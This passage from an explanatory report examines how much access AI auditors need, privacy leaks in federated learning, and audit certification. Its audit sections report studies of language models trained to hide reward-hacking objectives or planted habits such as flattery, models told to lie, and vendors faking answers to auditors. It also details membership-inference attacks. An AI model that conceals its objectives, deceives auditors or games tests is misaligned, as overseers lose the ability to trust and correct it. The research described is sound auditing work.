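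Sharing facts about borrowers can be lawful too. In 2006 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Spanish register through which lenders exchanged information on customers' debts and defaults. It held that such a register does not in principle restrict competition if the market isn't highly concentrated, the register doesn't reveal which lender supplied the information, and all lenders can use it on equal terms.

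### Safety talks between AI developers

AI developers face the same problem when they compare their models' faults. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only models already released. The companies may have left out unreleased models for fear of competition law. Anthropic has said that clearer rules would help determine whether and how developers can work together on safety standards. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that policymakers already have the tools to reassure developers.

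OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to cooperate anyway. By April 2026, they were sharing some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. In September, The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that the three had been discussing an industry standards body. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had just called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Days later, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed it was working with both rivals on safety.

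A standards body could set common test methods and a common format for fault reports, which would make results from different companies comparable. It could do this without seeing anyone's training data. But if the largest developers wrote the standards alone, they could choose tests that smaller rivals couldn't afford, so customers and smaller companies would need to help write them.

The public argument soon moved to a much riskier kind of cooperation, in which companies slow AI development together. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) describes a suit filed in September, which alleges that the four companies (SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI) coordinated such a slowdown and that paying subscribers may have suffered. The companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that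 would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat-digging" implies that the exemption would protect the leading companies from competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who heads the FTC, one of the two American competition agencies, also questioned the companies' sincerity.

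Competition law exists to stop companies from agreeing to limit what customers can buy, even for a good reason. An agreement to slow down would do that, but an agreement to report faults would not. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law allows developers more joint safety work than the dispute over an exemption suggests. That is probably true of shared tests and fault reports if the companies leave out prices, release dates and product plans. Unreleased models are a harder case, because a test result may reveal what a rival is about to launch. An independent tester could examine each company's model separately and warn the others only about faults that might affect them.

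## How much an overseer needs to see

An auditor who is limited to sending invented loan applications to the credit model sees only its decisions. Model owners prefer this kind of audit because it exposes so little, but it can find only some kinds of faults.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, and that this is the best place to start. They consider a model's outputs a better guide to its behaviour than its training data, because the same data can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness, depending on the developer's settings and methods, whereas the outputs come from the model that customers will use. Auditors can also keep using the same test when the developer redesigns the model. Cen and Alur accept that auditors can learn nothing from outputs about the developer's intentions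 or how carefully it worked.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors should see much more than a model's responses to their queries. Nobody can try every possible input, so queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out. An auditor with the weights can calculate which small change to an input would most affect the output, instead of guessing.

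Neither paper measured how much each further degree of access adds to an audit.

### Varying access, queries and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) set out to measure this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They simulated audits and varied three resources:

- **Access.** At the lowest level, the auditor sees only the model's answer. The next level adds the raw score or word probabilities behind the answer. Further levels add the model's hidden layers, which hold the intermediate steps of its calculation, starting with the layer nearest the output.
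- **Queries.** This is the number of questions the auditor can put to each model. For language models, it is the number of recorded conversations the auditor has.
- **Computing power.** This is the size of the auditor's own analysis program, counted in parameters.

A small neural network, called a probe, played the auditor. The researchers trained it on cases where they knew the right answer and tested it on new ones. They repeated this 64 times for each combination of resources, on three tasks:

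| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What is the difference between two groups' average predictions? | Is the reported answer genuine, or did the developer take it from a different input? | Did the model lie in its reply? |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
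| Queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Between 1 and 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 conversations for each model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| Measure | Mean absolute error | AUROC | AUROC |

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the estimated gap and the true one. If a model accepts 70% of one group and 60% of another, the gap is 0.10, and an estimate of 0.13 is off by 0.03. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

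The researchers plotted the results as level curves, each joining combinations of resources that give an equally good audit. Suppose 1,000 queries without access to any hidden layers work as well as 100 queries with access to one. Both combinations lie on the same curve, so the owner could refuse to show the layer and offer 900 more queries instead. But if the curve runs parallel to the query axis, extra queries don't improve the audit and can't replace access to hidden layers.

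### Averages need queries

Queries worked best as a replacement for access in the fairness task. Each classifier learned from computer-generated data with five inputs, one of which marked the person's group. During training, the researchers rewarded or penalised the gap between the groups to produce models that varied widely in fairness.

An auditor who saw only yes-or-no predictions was already accurate with 100 queries and a large probe. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. Using larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

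This is what one would expect, because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. Suppose the credit model refuses 6% of sound borrowers in one group and 10% in another. If the auditor tests m borrowers from each group, the typical error in the estimated gap is

√(0.06 × 0.94/m + 0.10 × 0.90/m)

With 50 borrowers per group, the sampling error is about 5 percentage points, which is more than the gap between the groups. With 5,000 per group, it is about half a point. Seeing the model's weights would not make the small sample much more useful.

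Subtracting one average from another takes almost no computing power. The larger probes probably did better only because they had to learn this calculation from examples.

### Fake answers need access

In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers made the substitution hard to spot by choosing a similar input for which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

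When the probe saw only yes-or-no answers, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries or the probe's size. On average, the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the one nearest the input added 0.05, and the middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped only when the probe could see more than the answers, and there was little gain beyond about 100 per model. The raw score alone gave near-perfect detection of a careless cheat, where the researchers did not match the confidence of the two answers.

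This result weakens part of the case Cen made with Alur two years earlier. They wrote that auditors can attribute black-box evidence definitively to the system under test, but auditors can do so only if the owner returns the model's real answers. The bank's vendor could send the auditor another applicant's decision whenever the real one looked bad, and further queries to the vendor's server wouldn't expose the switch. The auditor would need to see inside the model, get a cryptographic proof of each answer, or run the model on a machine the vendor doesn't control.

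### Lies depend on the model

The lie detection task used conversations from Liars' Bench, a public collection. In each one, a user asks whether a statement is true, such as whether Bishkek is the name of a city. A separate instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe receives the question and the reply but not the instruction.

Access to hidden layers mattered most here, but nearly all the benefit came from the layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 to the AUROC on average. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers, the probes averaged 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 they reached with 100 conversations and one hidden layer. With 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer, they reached 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

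The averages hide large differences between the four models. These are the scores for the largest probes:

| Model | 100 conversations, one hidden layer | 1,000 conversations, word probabilities only | 3,000 conversations, word probabilities only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.849 | 0.856 | 0.883 |
| Gemma | 0.930 | 0.901 | 0.932 |
| Llama | 0.936 | 0.884 | 0.915 |
| Qwen | 0.983 | 0.843 | 0.884 |

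Ten times as many conversations made up for the missing hidden layer in Mistral, but it took thirty times as many in Gemma. Even thirty times as many did not come close to making up for it in Qwen. A regulator that set its access rules after testing Mistral would therefore give an auditor of Qwen too little access.

### Limits of the experiments

The probes learned from labelled examples, but a real auditor seldom has thousands of known lies from the model under test. To see how much this matters, Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With full access and 3,000 conversations, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing on one new test, in which the models gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from users who had stated a harmful purpose.

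Training the probes on more conversations often made them worse at detecting new kinds of lies, and more access sometimes did too. The researchers suspect that the probes had overfit to the lies they were trained on. An auditor therefore can't assume that a detector trained on one known fault will find others.

The classifiers in the other two tasks had five inputs and were trained on invented data, so their results won't carry over directly to a real credit model. The probes also couldn't adapt each question to the previous answer, as a human auditor would. A better method might achieve more with the same resources, so the results show the minimum each combination can achieve.

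The most important limitation for confidential data is that no probe had access to a model's training data. The researchers suggest adding training data as a further level of access in future work.

### Searching for a hidden objective

One contest did give training data to an auditor. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue reward hacking and hide it, then asked teams that didn't know the objective to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data found the objective, but the team limited to ordinary queries did not.

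This supports Casper's side for open-ended searches, where the auditor doesn't know what is wrong. The evidence is thin, though, because there were only four teams. It also can't show whether the weights or the data mattered, because it compares a team that had both with one that had neither.

*AuditBench* itself is a larger test, with an AI agent as the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 language models one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to disclose it. The investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its habit. When the investigator could only chat with the model, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts.

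The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the models' internals. A second AI model wrote many different openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text, outside the chat format. This is black-box access, but it gives the auditor more control over the input than a chat window does.

Tools that read or changed the models' internals helped only with some models. On the easiest group, they raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained more effectively to keep their secret, they made the investigator slightly less successful. In the hardest group, no tool of any kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat.

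The investigator was part of the problem. In two-thirds of its attempts with a simpler version of the plain-text tool, it never used the tool. Some tools also produced false leads that distracted the investigator from questions that would have worked. Extra access therefore does little for an overseer who lacks the skill to use it.

None of these tools let the investigator read the training data. Reading it would have made the task easy, because Sheshadri and colleagues had planted each habit with thousands of documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it. An accidental fault, such as the credit bureau's bad week, would be much harder to spot in the data.

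### Questions that only the data or paperwork can answer

Cen and Alur agree with Casper and colleagues that training data is useful to auditors, who can check where it came from and how the developer cleaned it. Casper and colleagues add that auditors may need the data to trace a fault to its source, judge whether the developer respected copyright, or look for records that someone planted to corrupt the model. They cite researchers who searched widely used training datasets and found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked.

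Even with full access to a model, an auditor can't answer some questions, such as whether its training data was stolen. Suppose two vendors train identical programs on identical repayment records, but one licensed the records from a bureau and the other bought a stolen copy. The two models could have identical weights, so the auditor couldn't tell them apart by querying them or inspecting their weights. Reading the records wouldn't help either, since they are also identical. The auditor would need licences, delivery logs or the bureau's digital signatures.

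Other faults come from the objective the developer chose for the model. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook's News Feed, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes when ranking posts. Facebook's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An earlier review of the training procedure might have made the company justify the weighting.

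For the bank's credit model, the division looks roughly like this:

| Question | Are queries enough? | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model refuse more sound borrowers in one group than in another? | Yes, if there are enough of them | Repayment results from past loans |
| Does a shift in the fraud score cause wrongful refusals? | Yes | Repayment results from past loans |
| Did the vendor return the model's real answers? | No | Access to the internals, a proof, or control of the machine |
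| Did one bureau supply a faulty week of records? | No | Figures calculated from the training data |
| Did the vendor have the right to use the records? | No | Licences and delivery records |

The fraud score is the easy case. The auditor could take the applications of 1,000 past borrowers who repaid and submit each one twice, once with the old fraud score and once with the new one. If refusals jump with the new score, the auditor has found the cause without seeing any training records.

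The faulty week is harder to trace. If the wrongly recorded payments made the model predict too many defaults, the bank could detect this by comparing the model's predictions with what borrowers repaid. But a recession during the years the data covers could produce the same error, so the auditor has to learn something about the records to find the cause.

Charnock and colleagues describe three levels at which a developer could disclose its training data to an evaluator. At the minimal level, the evaluator learns mainly which topics and sources the developer included or left out. At the substantial level, the developer adds proportions, such as the share of the data that contains potentially dangerous information. At the comprehensive level, it gives a detailed breakdown, explains how it selected the data, and lets the evaluator run controlled queries. The levels are meant for tests of dangerous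 abilities, but they also suit the bank's case.

A list of sources would not show the faulty week, and the overall share of missed payments would be little better. Suppose the bureau supplied five years of records and borrowers normally miss 3% of payments. If every payment in one of those 260 weeks were recorded as missed, the overall share would rise only to about 3.4%, which would not look odd. A controlled query for the share of missed payments in each week would show that week at 100%.

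The auditor could therefore find this fault from 260 percentages, without reading any borrower's record. It would have to think of breaking the figures down by week, so its contract should let it request routine breakdowns by date, region and bureau without saying what it suspects. The auditor should also run the queries itself on the vendor's premises, since a vendor that knew about the bad week could leave it out. The auditor could start with queries to the model, move on to totals from the data, and ask for individual records only if a total looks wrong.

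## Whether shared results reveal the training data

A rival can sometimes work backwards from shared results to the records they came from, even though the results contain no borrower's record. This is true of the weekly percentages that would expose the credit bureau's bad week, the updates that partners exchange in federated learning, and the weights of a finished model.

### Membership inference

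Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. The attacker already has the record, such as a molecule's structure or a company's loan application. A drug company could use membership inference to learn which molecules a rival has tested, and so guess what the rival is working on. A bank could use it to learn that a manufacturer is a competitor's customer, then approach the manufacturer with a better offer.

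Shared updates can leak training data because of how training adjusts weights. MELLODDY, the drug companies' joint project, described each molecule by a long list of chemical features, each marked present or absent. In the model's first layer, the change to a weight is the input at that position multiplied by an error signal. If the feature is absent, the input is 0 and the weight doesn't change. A typical molecule has fewer than 70 features out of 32,000 positions, so it changes only a small, distinctive set of weights. Anyone who has the molecule's list and can see the update can check whether the two match.

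### MELLODDY's risk analysis

Pejo, Remeli and colleagues assessed this risk for MELLODDY in *Collaborative Drug Discovery* (2022). They considered two attackers, a participating company and the central server, and assumed that both would follow the protocol but study everything they received. They left out hackers, the cloud provider and deliberate sabotage. They concentrated on membership inference, the simplest leak, because an attacker who can't tell whether a record was in the training data probably can't reconstruct one.

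The researchers tested their attacks on ChEMBL, a public database of drug test results, which they split among ten simulated companies. One attack tried to detect whether a molecule was in a training batch by looking for its features in the companies' combined update. It counted the molecule as present if more than half of the weights attached to each of its features had changed. In tests on 200 molecules, the attack was right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It detected every molecule that was present, but gave a false alarm for about a third of the batches without the molecule.

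Another attack used only the finished trunk, the part of the model that all ten companies shared. The attacker trained a similar model, learned how its outputs differed between molecules in its training data and new ones, and looked for the same differences in the real trunk. This worked 62% of the time. The attacker needed suitable training data, which a rival drug company would have but the server would not.

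Oldenhof and colleagues cite this analysis for a higher figure, an accuracy above 90% against a single company's update. The analysis doesn't report that measurement. The closest number in it is 0.93, an estimate of the chance that at least one of the two attacks succeeds:

1 − (1 − 0.82)(1 − 0.6) ≈ 0.93

This figure is not an accuracy, since two coin tosses would score 0.75 by the same formula. Still, a figure above 90% is plausible for a single company, because its update draws on fewer molecules than the combined update and the attack became more accurate as batches got smaller.

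Masking the updates through secure aggregation therefore didn't stop the attacks. It hid whose molecule it was:

| What the attacker sees | What it can learn | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One company's update | This company used the molecule | Above 90%, according to Oldenhof and colleagues |
| The combined update | Some company used it | 82% |
| The finished trunk | Some company used it | 62% |
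| The masked total, as MELLODDY's server saw it | Almost nothing | Not measured |

Two simple defences helped. When the simulated companies set very small weight changes to zero before sending their updates, the attack on the combined update did no better than guessing, and the model's accuracy rose from 71% to 73%. Sending only a random selection of weights, as MELLODDY did, also weakened that attack, but in this test it cut the model's accuracy to about 55%. Neither defence is guaranteed to stop attacks that nobody has tried yet, and Pejo and colleagues warn that results on the companies' private data could differ.

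### Leaks from larger models

Language models have far more weights than MELLODDY's trunk, and their updates can reveal more. In *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on four models with up to 14 billion parameters, which 30 simulated clients fine-tuned together. Inside such a model, each piece of text becomes a vector, a list of up to 5,120 numbers. The update to a layer is a weighted sum of the vectors that went into it. Two vectors define a plane, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, any other text's vector will almost certainly lie off that plane. The attack measures how far a text's vector lies from the space that the update defines. A distance close to zero means the text was probably in the batch.

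The attacker needed only one client's update from one round, and the attack's AUC ranged from 0.73 to a perfect 1.00. AUC is the same measure as the AUROC in the lie detection tests.

Deng and colleagues did not test secure aggregation, which they considered too demanding for clients with limited computing power. That objection is weaker for banks, since ten drug companies managed it. Their results still roughly indicate what masking would achieve. Adding up the updates of 30 clients, each based on 16 texts, is much like computing one update from 480 texts. When they increased one client's batch to 512 short texts, the AUC was between 0.77 and 0.97, depending on which weights the client trained. A masked total would probably still reveal that some client had used a text, but not which client it was.

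Other attacks recover the data itself. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt private text from single clients' updates to Google's Gemma models. *SOMP* (2026) found that combining many texts in one update doesn't reliably hide the individual texts. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) attacked secure aggregation and recovered meaningful image data from the summed updates of four clients. Each client's batch held one or four small images, so the sum covered at most 16, and a consortium with large batches would be harder to attack.

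Masking also doesn't stop the finished model from revealing its training data. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) notes that a published result in medical research may reveal who donated cells even if nobody saw the hospitals' messages. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) tested membership inference on finished language models and reached an AUC of 0.775 under cautious training settings. The attack worked better when the attacker compared the fine-tuned model with the public model it started from. A vendor that gives customers a copy of a fine-tuned public model should assume they can make the same comparison.

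### When a partner leaves

Secure aggregation protects a company only while the group stays the same. In the earlier masking example, the updates of A, B and C added up to 7. If C then leaves and the next total is 3, the difference of 4 is C's update.

The subtraction is exact only if A and B send the same numbers as before. They rarely will, because the model has changed and each company is training on a new batch. If A now sends 6 and B sends −1, the total is 5, and the gap suggests that C's update was 2.

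An attacker can get around this by running a membership test in every round and comparing the results from before and after a company leaves. Pejo and colleagues simulated ten companies training together for 30 passes through the data, after which one left and the rest continued for another 30. The attacker tested for a molecule that only the departing company had. The test was positive in 26 of the first 30 passes and in none of the last 30. If the departure had made no difference, the probability of this result would be about 4 in 10 trillion. A company that joins partway through is exposed in the same way, because tests for its molecules start to succeed when it arrives.

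This is why Oldenhof and colleagues want contracts that let companies join or leave only in groups. If three of ten companies left together, the others could learn that one of the three had used the molecule, but not which. At least three companies must also remain, because in a group of two, each can subtract its own update from the total and see the other's. Under this rule, a company that wants to leave may have to wait for others. Fixed exit dates, perhaps once a year, would make the wait predictable, but a company that goes bankrupt or loses its connection won't keep to them. The remaining companies would then have to stop training, as MELLODDY's rules required, or accept the leak.

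Timing may also reveal which partners are taking part. Kotevska and colleagues cite an experiment on a supercomputer in which the communication time per round rose from about 33 seconds to 275 as the number of clients grew to 96. The clients spent most of that time waiting for one another. Anyone who can time the rounds therefore has a clue about which partners are absent, but nobody has yet shown that this is enough to identify one.

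### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change a published result. It does this by adding randomness to the calculation. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, let M be the randomised calculation, and let S be any set of possible results. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

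The parameter ε limits how much the result can depend on whether a given record is in the data, and a smaller ε sets a tighter limit. The parameter δ is a small allowance for cases where this limit fails. Suppose a rival thinks a certain borrower is equally likely to be in the data or not. Ignoring δ, the published result can raise the rival's confidence that the borrower is in the data to at most 52.5% when ε = 0.1, and to at most about 73% when ε = 1.

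The method works well for many of an auditor's questions. Suppose 20,000 payments to the bureau's lenders fall due each week and borrowers normally miss 3% of them. One payment can change the weekly count of missed payments by at most 1, so for ε = 0.1 the bureau would add random noise of about 10 to each count. With or without the noise, the auditor would see about 600 missed payments in a normal week and about 20,000 in the bad week.

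Each additional answer weakens the protection. If the bureau answered the same question 100 times with fresh noise, the auditor could average the answers and reduce the typical error from 10 to about 1. The values of ε add up, so k answers at ε each guarantee only kε. A borrower who makes monthly payments for five years affects 60 of the weekly counts. For that borrower, the whole table guarantees only ε = 6, at which a rival's confidence could in principle reach 99.8%.

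The bureau therefore has to set a total limit in advance and refuse further questions once the auditor has reached it. An auditor who asks for every possible breakdown of the results in the first year might be unable to ask about a new fault that appears later.

Training a model uses up the protection much faster, because every round draws on the data again. Pejo and colleagues tested this in a simplified setting, with all the data in one place and protection only for single records. Enough noise to bring ε down to 7.3 destroyed the model's accuracy. With a tenth of that noise, the model worked well, but ε was 184,365, which offers no meaningful protection. Hiding everything specific to one company would take even more noise, though it is the only defence they know of that provably protects a departing partner. MELLODDY rejected differential privacy for this reason and relied on secure aggregation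 and contracts.

Experiments on language models showed the same trade-off. In a task with two possible answers, Deng and colleagues found that enough noise to stop their attack cut the model's accuracy from 91% to 51%. With a tenth of that noise, accuracy was 84%, but the attack still had an AUC of 0.86 at the usual batch size. Kalikman and colleagues also recovered much of the text from updates with light noise, scoring above 70% on a measure of word overlap with the original. A company that says it "uses differential privacy" should therefore state its ε and whether the guarantee protects a single record or all of a partner's data.

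Even a small ε for single records leaves some business secrets exposed. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018) points out that such protection, by definition, doesn't hide properties of a dataset as a whole. A rival might still learn that a bank lends mostly to small farms. Kotevska and colleagues rewrite the inequality to hide whether an institution took part, but they leave open how a real consortium could meet it. They also caution that although an attack can disprove a privacy claim by succeeding too often, a failed attack proves little because a better one may exist.

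### Hidden updates also hide mistakes

Suppose ten banks train a fraud model together, and one of them has labelled a year of honest payments as fraud. The shared model starts blocking good customers at all ten. If the coordinator could see each bank's update, it might notice that one kept pulling the model in a different direction. But it could also run membership inference on every bank. Secure aggregation prevents both. Unless the banks can check an update without seeing it, they have to choose between exposing their customers and being unable to find the faulty data.

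The simplest check limits the size of each update. *ByzSFL* (2025) explains that this is easy when updates are visible and harder when they are encrypted. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) solves the problem by having each client use zero-knowledge proofs to show that its hidden update is within the permitted range. The system excludes clients that break the rules and still completes the sum, whereas some earlier systems had to abandon the round. It takes three rounds of messages regardless of the number of clients.

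A size limit catches only crude faults. If the limit were 10 in either direction, company C from the earlier example couldn't send 1,000. But it could send −10 instead of its true 4, which would change the total from 7 to −7. The bank with the wrong labels would pass too, because training on bad labels produces updates of ordinary size. Armadillo was also designed for large numbers of phones and laptops. Its tests assume that at most 5% of clients misbehave, but one bad bank in a group of ten is 10%.

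*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) goes further by scaling all updates to the same length. Each client publishes a commitment to every number in its update and can prove that the numbers are within range. A client then can't gain influence by sending a larger update, but it can still push the model in the wrong direction. If the updates were visible, the coordinator could favour those that resemble the majority. That might also penalise an honest bank with unusual customers, whose data may be the most useful to the others.

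### Scoring partners without seeing their updates

Another approach is to measure how much each partner improves the model. The standard measure is the Shapley value, which averages the improvement a partner brings to each group it could join. With ten partners, calculating it exactly means training a model for each of the 1,024 possible groups, counting the empty one. Secure aggregation also rules out the usual shortcuts, because it hides the individual updates they require.

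A partner can still do part of the calculation itself. It knows its own update and the total, so it can subtract its update from the total and test how the model performs without it. The change in performance is the partner's "leave-one-out" score. The weakness of this method is that each partner scores its own contribution.

*Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) proposes that partners score one another instead. Each partner reports how well the model performs with only its own update and with all the updates except its own. The server calculates partner A's score from the other partners' reports. Every comparison in those reports depends on A's contribution, while each other partner's contribution affects fewer of them, so the average mostly reflects A's contribution.

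Tests with nine clients on four image collections compared the resulting rankings with those from a close approximation of the Shapley value. On a scale where 1 means the same order, agreement was between 0.89 and 0.95 for the new score and between 0.55 and 0.82 for leave-one-out. With 15 clients, agreement for the new score fell to between 0.84 and 0.87. The new score also ranked a client with deliberately wrong labels lowest almost as often as the approximation did, which is close to what the ten banks need.

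The scores are less suitable for dividing up money. Suppose a model is worth 3 points, with A's data contributing nothing, B's 1 and C's 2. The Shapley values for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2, but the new method gives 0.75, 1 and 1.25, so A collects a quarter of the reward despite adding nothing. A partner can't raise its own score directly, but it can lower the others' scores by reporting false results. In a test with six clients, one client's reports accounted for as much as 31% of the influence on another's score.

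The method also requires a test set that every partner holds, so a partner could prepare for the test. It assumes that all partners take part in every round, and Jaramillo Velez and colleagues leave groups with changing membership to future work.

Pejo, Biczok and Frank (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, add that contribution scores can change considerably with the method used to combine the updates, and that partners can manipulate the scores by tampering with their updates. A low score is therefore a reason to investigate a bank rather than proof that its data is bad. The other banks could ask an auditor to examine the labels at that bank's premises, or have a program check them inside an enclave. Their contract should require each bank to accept such an examination, since a bank with the lowest score is unlikely to volunteer.

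## Whether a passed check holds after deployment

Suppose the auditor finds the credit bureau's week of bad data, the vendor retrains the credit model without it, and the new version gets 95% of the test cases right. The vendor shows the bank a certificate. The bank may take it to mean that the auditor ran the test correctly, that the model will do about as well on new applicants, and that the model the auditor tested will be the one deciding their applications. A cryptographic proof or an enclave can show that the test ran correctly, but the other two claims need separate evidence.

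Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a certified model can score over 99% on test data its owner knew in advance and under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. The cryptography in such an audit works as designed, but it proves only the model's score on the data the auditor used. The researchers reviewed nine published certification systems and found six at least partly vulnerable. They add that when one company audits another's model, it typically shows the model's owner the test data, and nothing forces the owner to finish the model before seeing that data.

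### Fix the model, then choose the test

Luck and colleagues' remedy is mostly a matter of order:

1. The vendor finishes the model and publishes a commitment to it.
2. The auditor draws a random sample of cases from the population the model will serve. The sample must be independent of both the model and its training data.
3. The vendor proves that the committed model reaches the required score on those cases.

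If the test cases are chosen after the model is fixed, the vendor can't fit the model to them. The proof system by Liang and colleagues already follows this order. Luck and colleagues add a mathematical guarantee that a model that passes such a test will perform about as well on other cases from the same population.

Fresh cases are hard to find because the vendor may already have trained the model on the bank's past loans, using the bureaus' records. The bank could use only loans it made after the bureaus last sent data to the vendor, but it would have to wait a year or more to learn who repaid. It would be quicker for the bureaus to leave a random sample of the bank's borrowers out of each delivery and keep those records for the auditor.

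Even then, the certificate would not cover the kinds of applicants the bank has always refused, because they leave no repayment records.

The remedy works for accuracy and for differences between groups. Luck and colleagues leave open how to certify properties that don't depend on a test set, such as whether the owner trained the model with differential privacy.

### How many fresh cases

Hoeffding's bound, a standard result in statistics, gives a sample size that works for any model. Let p be the model's true accuracy and p̂ its score on n independent cases. The chance that the score is off by ε or more is limited by

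Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To estimate accuracy within 2 percentage points with 99% confidence, the auditor sets ε to 0.02 and the right-hand side to 0.01, then solves for n:

n = ln(2/0.01) / (2 × 0.02²) ≈ 6,600

Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the sample to about 26,500 cases. Keeping the margin at 2 points and raising the confidence to 99.9% increases the sample much less, to about 9,500. The required sample size doesn't depend on the size of the model.

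The bound is cautious because it makes no assumption about the model's accuracy. If the model is about 95% accurate, methods that use the observed score reach a similar margin with roughly 1,000 cases. But an auditor who has to fix the sample size in advance can't assume the model will be that accurate.

The pass mark also needs a margin. Luck and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases for a margin of 2 percentage points. If the vendor promises an error rate of at most 6%, the auditor passes any model with a measured error rate of 8% or lower. A model with a true error rate of 6% or lower will then fail less than one time in a thousand, and a model with a true rate above 10% will pass just as rarely. A model with a true rate between 6% and 10% may pass or fail. A bank that can't tolerate more than 6% should therefore set the pass mark at 4% and accept that some adequate models will fail.

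Smaller groups need their own samples. If 5% of applicants belong to a minority, a random sample of 6,600 contains about 330 of them. For that group, the margin is about 9 points, which could hide serious unfairness.

### Using the same test twice

Hoeffding's bound assumes that the vendor chose the model without information from the test. Suppose version 4 fails and the auditor tells the vendor the exact score. The vendor changes how the model treats self-employed applicants, submits version 5 and sees the score rise, so it keeps the change. After many such rounds, the model may fit the 6,600 people in the test better than other people.

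*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) points out that this can happen even if the vendor never sees the test cases. The paper also cites reassuring evidence. When researchers retested image-recognition models on fresh data, absolute scores shifted, but the relative progress between models largely held up. A review of more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, found little severe overfitting from ordinary reuse.

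One explanation is that developers respond mainly to clear improvements in a single score, so they learn little about the test. An audit that reports several scores, such as accuracy for each group and each type of loan, reveals more about the test. In simulated attacks on four language-model benchmarks, Allouah and Duchi found that detailed feedback produced a false winner in 95% of trials on average, compared with 49% when the attacker saw only new highs in one overall score. These attacks were deliberate, so they don't show how often an honest vendor would end up with a misleading score.

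Telling the vendor only "pass" or "fail" reduces the damage. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a program that repeatedly tried to improve itself. Over 200 rounds, a language model proposed changes to a classifier, and the same test set was used to decide which to keep. Under other methods, up to 20.7% of accepted changes brought no real improvement. Sun and colleagues cut this to zero by returning only the decision and requiring stronger evidence as the rounds went on. Their final classifier was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives.

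A formula in *TAME* (2026) shows how much reuse widens the margin of error. For one score and one model at a time, it is

ε = √((k ln(T + 1) + ln(2T/δ)) / 2n)

Here T is the largest number of versions the auditor will test, k is the number of passes after which it replaces the test set, and δ is the accepted chance of error. The formula applies only if the vendor learns nothing from the test except whether each version passed. With 99% confidence, a limit of 20 versions and a new test set after the first pass, the margins are:

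| Test cases | Margin when used once | Margin when reused for up to 20 versions |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11.5 points | 16.8 points |
| 1,000 | 5.1 points | 7.5 points |
| 6,600 | 2.0 points | 2.9 points |
| 26,500 | 1.0 point | 1.5 points |

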